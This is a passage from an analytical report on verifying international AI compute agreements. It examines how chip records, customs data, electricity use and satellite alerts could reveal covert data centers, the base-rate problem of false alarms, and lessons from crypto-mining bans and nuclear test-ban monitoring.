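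Delays also create gaps between the number of chips sold and the number in use. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and it may take weeks or months more before the chips are running in a data center. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave had 79,000 chips that it had bought but could not yet power. Under a compute agreement, the sales records would look the same whether 79,000 chips were idle because of a routine delay or stockpiled for a secret site.

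Even a single company's records can be hard to interpret. Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that the rest may have gone to China. Nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows for the possibility that none of them went there.

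Monitors under an actual agreement should be able to account for chips better than Epoch can, because governments could require manufacturers to hand over serial numbers and inspectors could count the chips at declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends relying more on tracking chips than on searching for secret data centers, partly because several smaller sites may be able to train a model together. But monitors would have to use invoices, some from companies that no longer exist, to reconstruct the history of the millions of chips made before tracking began.

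### Customs data and company networks

Customs data can also help track the hardware. An international sale should appear twice, as an export in one country's records and an import in the other's. A program can compare the two figures for each pair of countries and type of product, estimate the usual gap, and flag changes. A simple score is the current gap minus the average past gap, divided by how much the gap normally varies from month to month. An analyst might look at any score above 3.

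Suppose country A reports exporting $1 billion of AI servers to country B in a year, while B reports importing only $780 million from A. The $220 million gap, enough to buy about 7,000 H100s, can arise even if both countries report accurately and there is no violation. Perhaps $150 million of the servers passed through B's port to a buyer in a third country, and another $100 million were still at sea on December 31. That leaves $750 million. Import figures usually include freight and insurance, while export figures usually don't, so if these add 4%, B will record $780 million. A gap can also arise if the two customs services classify the same shipment differently, for example as computers in one country and computer parts in the other.

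A program can learn to expect such gaps if trade is fairly stable, but trade in AI hardware isn't. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so one year's pattern is a poor guide to what is normal the next. A sudden surge in a region's chip imports, far beyond what its declared sites need, would be a good reason to ask where the chips went. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that such a surge would indicate a violation, but that seems too strong, because the importer could be a distribution hub or a company stocking up before a new tariff.

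A violator might also use domestically made chips, which would leave little trace in customs data. By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Monitors could look for imports of other specialized data center components, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking the suppliers for their documents. But many of the larger items, such as chillers and generators, also go to hospitals and factories.

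Buyers who want to avoid attention can use shell companies, which are registered but do little business of their own. Most of the Chinese chip sellers who spoke to journalists said they used several distributors and overseas shells, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Software can map such networks by treating companies, directors, addresses and bank accounts as points and drawing a line between any two that a record connects. It might then flag a six-month-old company that has ordered $100 million of servers, has no building to put them in, and shares a director with a known smuggler.

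Legitimate data centers can look similar. Technology companies often own them jointly with outside investors through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to hold a single project. Some of xAI's data centers have joint owners, and Meta's Hyperion will too. A special-purpose vehicle may be new and have no staff, yet be buying an enormous amount of equipment. Shared addresses are also weak evidence, because one registration agent may provide the official address for thousands of unrelated firms.

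Banks already run a search like this on a huge scale. Their software flags signs of money laundering, such as transfers that don't fit a customer's history. Staff review the alerts and report the suspicious ones to the government. This sometimes works very well. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led US investigators to an international bribery scheme, and they seized more than $100 million.

Most of the banks' alerts are probably wrong, though. People in the industry often put the share above 90%, but that figure is rough at best because it comes largely from consultants and software vendors. Banks also seldom learn whether the cases they report involved real crimes. The industry tends to call the share of alerts that are wrong the "false-positive rate", a term that normally means the share of honest payments that are flagged. A program could flag only one in a thousand honest payments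 and still produce mostly wrong alerts, because nearly all payments are honest. The problem may be smaller for chips, since large purchases are rare enough for analysts to examine each one.

### Steady demand for electricity

Chips that train a model run day and night, so a data center's demand for electricity changes little. The load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand, measures how steady demand is. A site that draws 1 megawatt around the clock has a load factor of 1. An office that draws 1 megawatt for ten hours and 0.25 megawatts for the other fourteen has a load factor of 0.56. With hourly meter readings, a program can also compare nights with days, weekends with weekdays and summer with winter, then pick out customers who resemble known data centers.

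Koopmanschap and Barten list many other customers with steady loads. The table adds some clues that might help an analyst tell them apart.

| Customer | Why demand is steady | Possible clue that it isn't an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | Mining chips run constantly | Demand drops when electricity prices jump |
| Cold-storage warehouse | Refrigeration runs day and night | Demand rises in hot weather; trucks come and go |
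| Telephone exchange | Network equipment is always on | The phone company can explain the site |
| Smelter, paper mill or chemical plant | Stopping the process is costly | Raw materials arrive and products leave |
| Ordinary data center | Servers are always on | Little that a meter would show |

None of these clues is conclusive, because an AI data center could also cut its demand when prices rise, and it too needs more cooling in summer. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably misses some Chinese sites. Analysts could plausibly check every one, along with the mines and factories that use as much power. Checking every site that uses 0.1 megawatts would be hopeless, because millions of ordinary businesses use that much.

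Cryptocurrency mines are hard to tell apart from AI data centers in electricity records, as they are in satellite images. In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mines but knew the maximum demand of only 101. Together, those 101 could draw 10,275 megawatts, about as much as 10 million H100s.

The EIA found these mines by searching trade publications, company reports and news articles, and from miners' replies to letters from members of Congress, rather than by analyzing electricity loads. It had both a location and a capacity for only 52 sites. The agency started a compulsory survey of miners to get better data, but discontinued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still lists better tracking of mines as an option for the federal government.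 The EIA's difficulty partly reflects its limited legal powers, and an agency with access to every meter would do better. But it shows how little a government may know about large computing sites on its own territory, even when their owners aren't hiding them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests estimating from a site's energy use how many operations its chips have performed. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would use about 700 megawatt-hours to pass 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed cap. About 65 average American homes use that much in a year, so the run would not be visible in national statistics. Even a run of 10²⁷ operations, which would take a thousand times as much energy, could be hidden by uncertainty about how much electricity other users consume. The EIA's low and high estimates for American bitcoin mining differ by 66 terawatt-hours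 a year, enough for more than 90 such runs. Monitors would therefore need readings from individual sites.

A violator could keep its demand off the public grid by generating its own power. Private generation isn't suspicious in itself. For example, one Pennsylvania cryptocurrency mine takes its electricity directly from the nuclear plant next door. In Rockdale, Texas, two cryptocurrency mines that may each need up to 500 megawatts occupy the site of a former aluminum smelter. If someone put a secret cluster in an old smelter, the site would already have a large grid connection and a history of steady demand.

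### What happened when governments looked for miners

The search for illegal cryptocurrency miners is the closest thing to a real test of these methods. After China banned mining in 2021, government agencies and state-owned companies looked for abnormal power use and traced internet addresses, according to The Block's *China’s escalated crypto mining crackdown sparks a new round* (2021). The addresses were useful because most miners connect to a mining pool, an online service that combines their work and divides the earnings.

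Zhejiang's investigators screened nearly 4,700 internet addresses that they suspected of cryptocurrency mining. They traced 184 addresses to 77 public bodies and began by inspecting more than 20 of those, as The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021) reports. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that investigators eventually found that 34 state-owned bodies had mined deliberately, while at another 32, malware had taken over computers or other devices to mine for someone else. The authorities shut down 68 mining machines and punished 48 people.

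Investigators were right that mining was happening at all 66 places, but if they had called each one a deliberate violation of the ban, they would have been wrong 48% of the time. The totals leave out any suspected addresses where no mining was found, so they don't provide a false-positive rate for the original screening. Under a compute agreement, monitors might similarly be right about a forbidden training run on chips that a company had rented to a dishonest customer, or find a hidden data center that the national government knew nothing about.

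Neighboring Jiangsu province found about 4,500 addresses linked to illegal mining, a fifth of them at public institutions. Fortune (2021), citing the Chinese outlet The Paper, reported that they used 260,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. That is an average of nearly 11 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but only 2.4 kilowatts per address, about as much as an electric kettle. Power records could hardly have exposed such small users, so investigators probably relied mainly on internet traffic. Internet traffic would reveal less about AI training, because the heaviest traffic in a training cluster passes between its own chips, and an operator can disconnect the whole cluster from the internet.

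The ban did not end mining in China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) shows China's share of the world's bitcoin mining falling to zero in July and August 2021, then jumping to 22% in September. The researchers doubted that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month, and thought it more likely that many had kept mining throughout and used foreign proxy servers to disguise their location. The same data put 3% of world mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, though the researchers knew of no significant mining in either country. Monitors who relied on these figures would have concluded in August that mining in China had stopped, and would have suspected Ireland of hosting it.

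Chinese officials had legal authority and help from the police and power companies, but some small bitcoin miners still escaped them by making deals with factories, whose own electricity use could hide the mining. China's share of world bitcoin mining had recovered to 14% by the end of October 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*. The recovery doesn't prove that detection failed, since officials may have been searching less.

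Malaysia has had more visible success with small sites. *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports that the authorities, working with the national utility, seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026. That is about 25 machines per raid. If each machine drew 3 kilowatts, which is typical of modern mining machines, the average site used about 75 kilowatts, less power than 100 H100s would use.

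But the Malaysian miners were stealing their electricity. A utility can detect theft by comparing the power it sends into a neighborhood with the total on customers' bills, and theft-detection software flags meters that read too low. A government-backed secret data center could pay its bill, and its meter would show high, steady use. Error rates for theft detection are therefore weak evidence of how often a search for covert compute would go wrong.

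Combs (2026) reports in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* that Iran is offering rewards for tips about unauthorized mining. Scher and colleagues also expect whistleblowers to help enforce an AI agreement, because they think states would sign one only if many people were already worried about AI.

### Which records a suspect state controls

The searches in China and Malaysia were domestic, so officials could order utilities to help and could enter the buildings. Foreign monitors would start with much less access.

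| Record | Available without the suspect's help | Under the suspect's control |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Foreign makers' sales records; public financial reports | Domestic makers' sales records |
| Customs | Exports that other countries record | Imports; movements within the country |
| Payments | Transfers through foreign banks | Transfers between domestic banks |
| Electricity | Published statistics, company reports and news | Meter readings; requests for grid connections |

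Countries have access to different records. The United States can demand records from Nvidia but not from Huawei. China can't demand Nvidia's records, but it can read the detailed financial reports that American companies publish.

Researchers disagree about whether monitoring electricity use requires the utility's cooperation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* includes energy monitoring among national technical means because spies could obtain data from the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as a method that needs the utility's cooperation. Espionage might well work, but monitors with stolen readings couldn't ask the utility to explain an unusual one, and publishing the readings might reveal how the monitors got them.

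If monitors rely on official cooperation, a government hiding a data center could order a state-owned utility to alter the electricity readings before handing them over. Import records are somewhat harder to falsify because monitors can compare them with the exporting country's figures, and a false entry would create a mismatch that customs software checks for.

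## How many false alarms would a worldwide search produce?

Most alerts in a worldwide search for covert compute would probably be false, as with banks' alerts about money laundering, because nearly all the sites examined would be innocent. If a program examined a million sites, five of them covert, and wrongly flagged only one innocent site in a thousand, it would produce about 1,000 false alerts and at most 5 true ones.

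### From error rates to precision

Analysts can calculate precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability. They multiply the base rate by the detection rate to get the true alerts, as a share of all sites examined. They multiply the share of sites that are innocent by the false-positive rate to get the false alerts. Precision is the true alerts divided by the total:

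precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The figures in the table are illustrative and probably overstate how well the software would perform.

| | Sites | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 5 | 99% | 4.95 |
| Innocent | 999,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The precision is 4.95 ÷ 1,004.95, or about 0.5%, so analysts would have to check roughly 200 alerts for each covert site they found. Perfect detection would barely help, because it would add only 0.05 true alerts. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise the precision to nearly 5%.

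Stefan Axelsson gave an early account of this problem for automated alarms in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which considered software that watches a computer network for break-ins. In the paper's example, a few dozen computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. If the software caught every attack and wrongly flagged one innocent event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms would be real. In published tests of real detectors, Axelsson found that the best came close to the rate of one in 100,000, but several had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

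The "fallacy" in the title is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging a test result. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. A minister who hears that a program is "99% accurate" could easily make the same mistake about a data center it flags.

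### Nobody knows the base rate

The five covert sites in the example are an assumption, and the precision depends heavily on it. With the same error rates, different numbers of covert sites among the million would give these results:

| Covert sites | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
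| 150 | 149 | 1,000 | 13% |

Estimates of how much compute is hidden don't show how many sites hold it. The AI Futures Project, a research group, published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which an international deal slows AI development. The group's median estimate for a secret project, before allowing for detection, was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could be at one enormous site or spread across 150 sites of 10,000 each. In a follow-up post, *Additional Research for Plan A* (2026), the group said its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remained substantially uncertain.

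If the other state is complying, every alert is false, however good the software is. The precision analysts expect therefore depends partly on how much they trust the other government. Two agencies could run the same program on the same images and reasonably disagree about how likely an alert is to be true, if one thinks cheating is common and the other thinks it is rare.

### Counting the look-alikes

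The number of sites examined also depends partly on what counts as a site. If a program divided China into tiles 300 meters across, it would have to score more than 100 million of them, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce over 100,000 false alerts. The real number would probably be much lower, because most tiles would show farmland, desert or mountains, which are easy to dismiss. A false-positive rate applies only to the mix of places on which it was measured, so it makes more sense to count the innocent buildings that resemble a data center than to count tiles.

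The most obvious look-alikes are other data centers. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimate that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. They added up the sites that big technology companies reported, checked the total against the industry's electricity use, and estimated that about 140 sites are above 100 megawatts. From this they estimated that about 400 more are between 10 and 100 megawatts. They give their range for the total a 70% chance of containing the true number. The low and high ends of that range equal the sums of the low and high ends of their ranges for the two size groups, so it may be wider than necessary.

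Smaller data centers are harder to count. Pilz and Heim estimate with 70% confidence that 10,000 to 30,000 have a capacity above 0.1 megawatts. One industry source listed just under 5,000 data centers, while another's figures implied about 21,000 after an adjustment for sites that companies run for themselves. Both sets of estimates date from July 2023, before much of the recent construction boom, and Pilz and Heim expected them to miss many small company-owned sites and Chinese ones. They estimate that roughly 20% of the world's data centers are in China, which would be 2,000 to 6,000. They give no figure for sites above 1 megawatt, which could hold 1,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten can only narrow the number of those sites to between about 1,325 and 30,000.

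These counts matter because satellite images probably can't distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. A program that never mistook a warehouse for a data center could still flag hundreds of legitimate data centers above 10 megawatts. Monitors could exclude the ones they already knew about, and a complete international register of large data centers would help a lot. But a treaty that covers only AI chips might not require owners of ordinary data centers to declare anything.

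Other buildings add many more candidates. In the 2018 survey behind the EIA's *Cooling towers in commercial buildings* (2024), 3% of smaller US commercial buildings had a cooling tower. The country had about 5.9 million commercial buildings that year, nearly all of them in the smaller group, so about 180,000 smaller buildings had one. Because the percentage is rounded, the true number could be from about 150,000 to 200,000. If a program flagged all of them and five were covert, its precision would be about 0.003%. Factories would add more candidates, since the survey covers only commercial buildings.

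A sensible program would not flag every cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents would have tall arrays of towers on the ground, while many commercial buildings have smaller units on the roof. Large ground-mounted arrays beside small buildings must be much rarer than cooling towers in general, but the survey recorded only whether a building had a cooling tower, so it can't be used to estimate how much rarer. If one in 100 of the 180,000 buildings had such an array, the United States would have 1,800 look-alikes; if one in 1,000 did, it would have 180, which a small team could check.

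### Does a second source help?

Monitors would presumably compare an image alert with other evidence, such as electricity records. Suppose a second program, which looks for steady power use, also flags 90% of the covert sites that the image program caught. How much it helps depends on how many of the 1,000 false alerts it also flags.

| Evidence | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
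| Images alone | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Images and power, independent errors | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Images and power, shared errors | 4.5 | 300 | 1.5% |

In the middle row, the power program flags 1% of innocent sites, whether or not the image program flagged them. In the last row, it flags 30% of the innocent sites that the image program flagged, because the same features trigger false alarms in both.

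Before any alert, the odds that a given site is covert are about 1 to 200,000. An image alert is 990 times as likely at a covert site as at an innocent one (99% divided by 0.1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 202. If the errors are independent, a power alert is 90 times as likely at a covert site (90% divided by 1%), which raises the odds to 90 to 202, a probability of 31%. If the errors are shared, a power alert is only three times as likely at a covert site (90% divided by 30%), and the odds rise only to 3 to 202, a probability of 1.5%.

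Testing the power program alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it could flag 1% of all innocent sites in both cases. The difference would show up only among sites that the image program had already flagged, so developers would need to test the power program on those sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe visual and power monitoring as independent because a data center disguised as a normal building may still use an abnormal amount of power, and vice versa. This is a good argument that each method can catch sites the other misses, but it doesn't show that false alerts are independent, and there are physical reasons to doubt that they are. In a refrigerated warehouse, the large amount of cooling equipment that the image program flags and the high power use day and night have the same cause. The same is true of a hospital, a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data center.

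Suppose 700 of the 1,000 false alerts were dry warehouses with misleading roofs and 300 were buildings with heavy cooling. The power program would rule out nearly all the warehouses but might flag all 300 heavily cooled buildings, roughly as in the last row. A better image program would not necessarily make the combination more precise, because it might stop flagging the warehouses, which the power program would have ruled out anyway, but still flag the heavily cooled buildings.

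Trade records would probably help rule out hospitals and cold stores, which don't import thousands of servers. They would help less with ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines, whose owners do buy large amounts of computing hardware. Trade records also list companies rather than buildings, so analysts would first have to work out who owned the site in an image. Paperwork can also cause false alarms that checking several sources doesn't catch. Suppose a government had declared a data center under its previous owner's name. Images, power records and import records could all correctly suggest a data center, and monitors might still wrongly conclude that it was undeclared.

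Sensors on the ground have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten describe sensors that detect noise, vibration from compressors and fans, and electromagnetic signals from computers. They see these as a way to confirm a suspicion, since the sensors have to be near the site. Vibration from a compressor would add little if the image program had already flagged the cooling equipment. Electromagnetic signals might rule out a cold store, but probably not a cryptocurrency mine.

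Some sources are less likely to be wrong for the same reasons as images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests searching social media posts and news reports for signs of hidden construction. A post by an electrician who worked on the site could be mistaken or malicious, but the cause wouldn't be a large chiller on the roof, which could mislead someone studying an image. Chip serial numbers and the testimony of former employees have the same advantage.

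*Global Renewables Watch* provides some evidence of how well a second check removes false alerts. It used one program to find solar farms around the world and another to filter out the first one's mistakes. On a test set, the filter raised precision from 24% to 51%, while the share of real installations found fell from 21.6% to 19.6%. These figures imply that the filter kept about 91% of the correct detections and about 28% of the false ones, much like the shared errors in the example, probably because both programs examined the same pictures. Electricity records would probably work better as a second check, although nobody has published a comparable test for data centers.

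### Scanning the same sites again

A search would also run many times, perhaps every month as new images arrived. If errors recur because of how buildings look, the first scan produces 1,000 false alerts and later scans produce the same 1,000. Analysts can clear those buildings once and keep a list. But they learn nothing new from the repeated alerts, so twelve alerts about one hospital are no stronger evidence than a single alert.

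If clouds, snow or odd shadows instead caused a different 1,000 innocent sites to be flagged each month, there would be about 12,000 false alerts in a year. Monitors could easily remove most of them by waiting for a second alert at the same place. The chance of an innocent site being flagged in two given scans would be one in a million, so about one innocent site would be flagged in both. If the covert sites were also flagged independently each time, 4.9 of the five would pass on average, and precision would rise from 0.5% to 83%.

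The false alarms would be a mix of temporary and recurring errors. Weather changes from one image to the next, but a cryptocurrency mine still has the same chillers next month. Repeated scans would therefore quickly remove the errors caused by weather, but not those caused by mines and other buildings that resemble data centers. Keeping a list of cleared sites to ignore also carries a risk, because an owner could later replace the mining chips with AI chips. The building might look the same, and its alert would be ignored.

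Developers can use cleared alerts to retrain the program. *Global Renewables Watch* added mistaken detections to its training examples, labeled as mistakes. For wind turbines, this and better data cleaning raised precision from 60% to 91%, and the share of turbines found rose from 71% to 82%. Retraining should reduce false alarms from warehouses, which look different from data centers. But if developers labeled ordinary data centers as mistakes, the program might learn to ignore AI data centers too.

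### Choosing the threshold

Without better software or more data, monitors can reduce false alerts only by raising the alert threshold, which makes them miss more covert sites. The table shows how a program might perform at four thresholds when five of a million sites are covert. The rates are again illustrative, and the last column assumes that missing one covert site doesn't change the chance of missing another.

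| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alerts | Precision | Chance of missing at least one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 60% | 0.001% | 10 | 23% | 92% |
| High | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 4% | 41% |
| Low | 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Very low | 99.9% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

Each step down the table adds more false alerts per extra site found than the step before. Raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% finds 1.5 more sites on average and adds 90 false alerts, or 60 for each extra site. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% finds only 0.045 more sites on average and adds 9,000 false alerts, or 200,000 for each extra site.

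Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. As Axelsson explains, every curve runs from a program that flags nothing to one that flags everything. A program that flagged sites at random would follow the straight line between those two points, so a useful program has to be above that line. Monitors move along the curve when they change the threshold, and better software or data can raise the curve.

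A single figure from a test, such as the perfect detection rate of Clymer's classifier above 10 megawatts, can therefore mislead. Two governments using the same program could also get very different numbers of alerts if they set different thresholds, so they would need to compare thresholds before comparing results.

### Can analysts check every alert?

Low precision may not matter if an alert is only a reason to look more closely. Doctors use screening tests this way, following a positive result with a more accurate test before they treat anyone. On this view, the image program in the example did very well. It reduced a million sites to about 1,000 and had a 95% chance of keeping all five covert ones. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly recommend satellite images as a first filter, with other methods to confirm the results.

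I think this reply is right in principle, but it depends on how many sites analysts can examine. No organization exists to run such a search, so we have to assume some numbers. If checking an alert against better images, permits and company records takes four hours, 1,000 alerts would take one analyst 500 working days. A team of 25 could finish in four weeks, which would be soon enough if a violator needed nine months to reach a dangerous capability. Under the strictest proposed cap, which 10,000 H100s could exceed in three days, finishing in time would take nearly 170 analysts.

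The same 25 analysts would need about 14 years to check the roughly 180,000 smaller American buildings with cooling towers. Running the software is comparatively cheap. *Global Renewables Watch* scanned the whole world for about $280 to $2,000 in rented computing, using images already on hand. Other software could do some of the analysts' work, but it might repeat the first program's mistakes if it relied on the same images and records.

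Inspections are likely to be scarcer than analysts' time, because each one needs the other state's consent or a treaty right. Suppose an agreement allowed 20 challenge inspections a year. If the second source's errors were independent of the first's, about 14 sites would remain, and inspectors could visit them all. If the two sources shared errors, about 304 would remain, and visiting them all would take 15 years. If inspectors chose 20 of those at random, they would have only about a one-in-four chance of visiting at least one covert site in the first year. Analysts could improve those odds by ranking the sites, if they had evidence to tell them apart.

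Every extra filter also removes some real sites. The image program keeps 99% of them and the power program keeps 90% of those, so the chance that all five covert sites reach the inspectors is 56%. Monitors could reduce that loss by following up some sites that only one source had flagged, but this would use more of their limited inspections.

Many false alerts can also make people careless, even when they have time to check them all. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false. No one had tested this in computer security at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations, paper mills and large ships. Those studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system well before half of its alarms were false. Monitors who expected most alerts to be false might cope better, but a violator could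 still benefit if the monitors got used to dismissing alerts.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks. Acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, and ignoring them all makes the system useless. The paper proposes responding to signals according to policies based on waiting times. For a compute cap, monitors could start with checks that take little effort, wait for another image if the breakout time allowed, and request an inspection only if they were still suspicious.

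## What happened when earlier treaties relied on automatic detection?

The software used to detect secret nuclear tests lists about as many false events as real ones. It has done so for more than two decades without causing frequent accusations, because analysts review the list and delete the mistakes. The best-known disputes, over a suspected Russian test in 1997 and an alleged Chinese one in 2020, began with real tremors whose cause was uncertain.

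### How test-ban monitors correct their software

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it haven't done so. Its monitoring organization, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide sensor network that records vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive material in the atmosphere. The CTBTO (2026) counts 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

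At each seismic station, a program compares the signal's average strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) reported that as many as 90% of these detections were false. Another program, Global Association, then looks for sets of detections at different stations that a single event could have caused, given how fast seismic waves travel. It issues lists of events after about one, four and six hours.

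Analysts work through the six-hour list. They correct arrival times, delete false events, separate events the software merged, and add ones it missed. About 60% of the events in their finished bulletin come from the automatic list, according to *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026). The rest come from other searches, some of which start from scratch. In 2013 the automatic list contained 54,327 events, about 150 a day, and the analysts' list contained 42,782.

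Analysts discarded over 58% of the events the software reported in the data behind *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026), and Arora and colleagues put the share at about half. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) compared the automatic list for the western United States with records from much denser local networks and found that 49% of the listed events were false.

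These odds are much better than the 0.5% precision in the worldwide search for data centers imagined earlier. The mistakes are also less serious. A false event here is usually a set of unrelated detections that happened to fit together, and even a real event is nearly always an earthquake or a mining blast. The CTBTO leaves it to governments to judge whether any event was a nuclear test. Governments can see the automatic lists too, so one could react to an event that an analyst was about to delete, but neither of the disputes below began that way.

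Analysts often reject an event because of stations that recorded nothing. The Global Association software uses only the stations with a detection, but an analyst also checks which other stations should have detected an event of that size. If a sensitive station nearby recorded nothing, the event probably didn't happen. Monitors of a compute cap could use missing evidence in a similar way. For example, a supposed data center with no fiber-optic connection is probably something else.

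### What NET-VISA changed

NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that Arora and colleagues began developing in 2009, makes this reasoning automatic. It learns from past bulletins how often events occur in each region, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, and how much noise each station records. It gives each possible event a score, which is the probability of the observations if the event happened divided by their probability if it didn't. If a station would normally detect 90% of such events but didn't detect this one, the program multiplies the score by 0.1. It deletes events that score below 1.

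The table compares NET-VISA with Global Association, first in the developers' test on a week of data and then in routine operation from July 2018 to July 2019.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Test: share of 832 real events found | 69.7% | 88.5% |
| Test: share found at magnitude 2 to 3 (36 events) | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| Operation: share of events in the reviewed bulletin found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
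| Operation: share of automatic events not in the reviewed bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events in the test, but in operation it hardly reduced the share of reported events that were false. (The last row somewhat overstates that share, because the reviewed bulletin leaves out real events that too few stations recorded.) The share hardly fell partly because of the threshold the developers chose. With a higher threshold, at which NET-VISA found only as many real events as the old program, its precision would have been at least 38 percentage points higher. CTBTO staff cared more about missed events. When they decided how much past data the program should learn from, they gave a false event only a tenth of the weight of a missed one. That seems sensible when an analyst can delete a false event quickly and nobody outside the organization has to explain it.

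Analysts' decisions are the usual standard for judging the software, but analysts sometimes miss real events, so some of the "false" events were real. In one trial, staff showed analysts 116 NET-VISA events that were missing from a finished list, and the analysts accepted 42 of them. Arora and colleagues checked both lists against 132 events from a national earthquake catalog for the continental United States. The analysts' list included 3% of them, and NET-VISA's included 14%.

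Analysts took years to adopt NET-VISA. Arora (2013) told a CTBTO conference that it had been running continuously at the data center since June 2012. Analysts only began using it routinely in January 2018, as a supplement to the old program. *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes continued testing of new versions, and *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (2025) describes further changes. The delay did little harm because earthquakes behave much as they did in 2009. But the designs of AI data centers change every few years, so a detector that took nine years to reach analysts would be built to find outdated designs.

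### The Kara Sea, 1997

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. US satellites had already photographed activity at the site that looked like preparations for a test. American officials suspected that Russia had broken the treaty it had signed less than a year before, and asked Moscow for an explanation. Russia replied that the tremor was an earthquake. By August 28, the *Washington Times* had reported the American suspicion.

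Closer analysis put the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers from the test site. Seismologists outside the government, including Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University, compared its waves with those of an earlier Russian nuclear test and concluded that it was an earthquake. A much smaller tremor in the same area about four hours later looked like an aftershock.

After a panel of outside experts reviewed the evidence, the CIA announced on November 4, eighty days after the event, that the tremor was not nuclear and almost certainly had nothing to do with the activity on Novaya Zemlya. The agency still wouldn't say for certain that it was an earthquake.

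The sensors and satellites had both worked, but it was a mistake to treat their observations as confirming each other. Activity at a test site is weak evidence of a test, because test sites are nearly always active. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and both countries were carrying them out at the time. Open Nuclear Network's *Strengthening Nuclear Test Ban Monitoring and Verification* found maintenance or construction at all four of the American, Russian, Chinese and North Korean sites it studied in 2023 and 2024. It concluded that conventional explosions in tunnels are nearly impossible to distinguish from subcritical experiments or very small nuclear tests in satellite images.

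An image of a new building with large chillers could mislead monitors of a compute cap in the same way. If customs software also flagged a missing shipment of servers in the same province that month, the two alerts might seem to confirm each other, even though new buildings and missing shipments are both common.

### The charge against China, 2026

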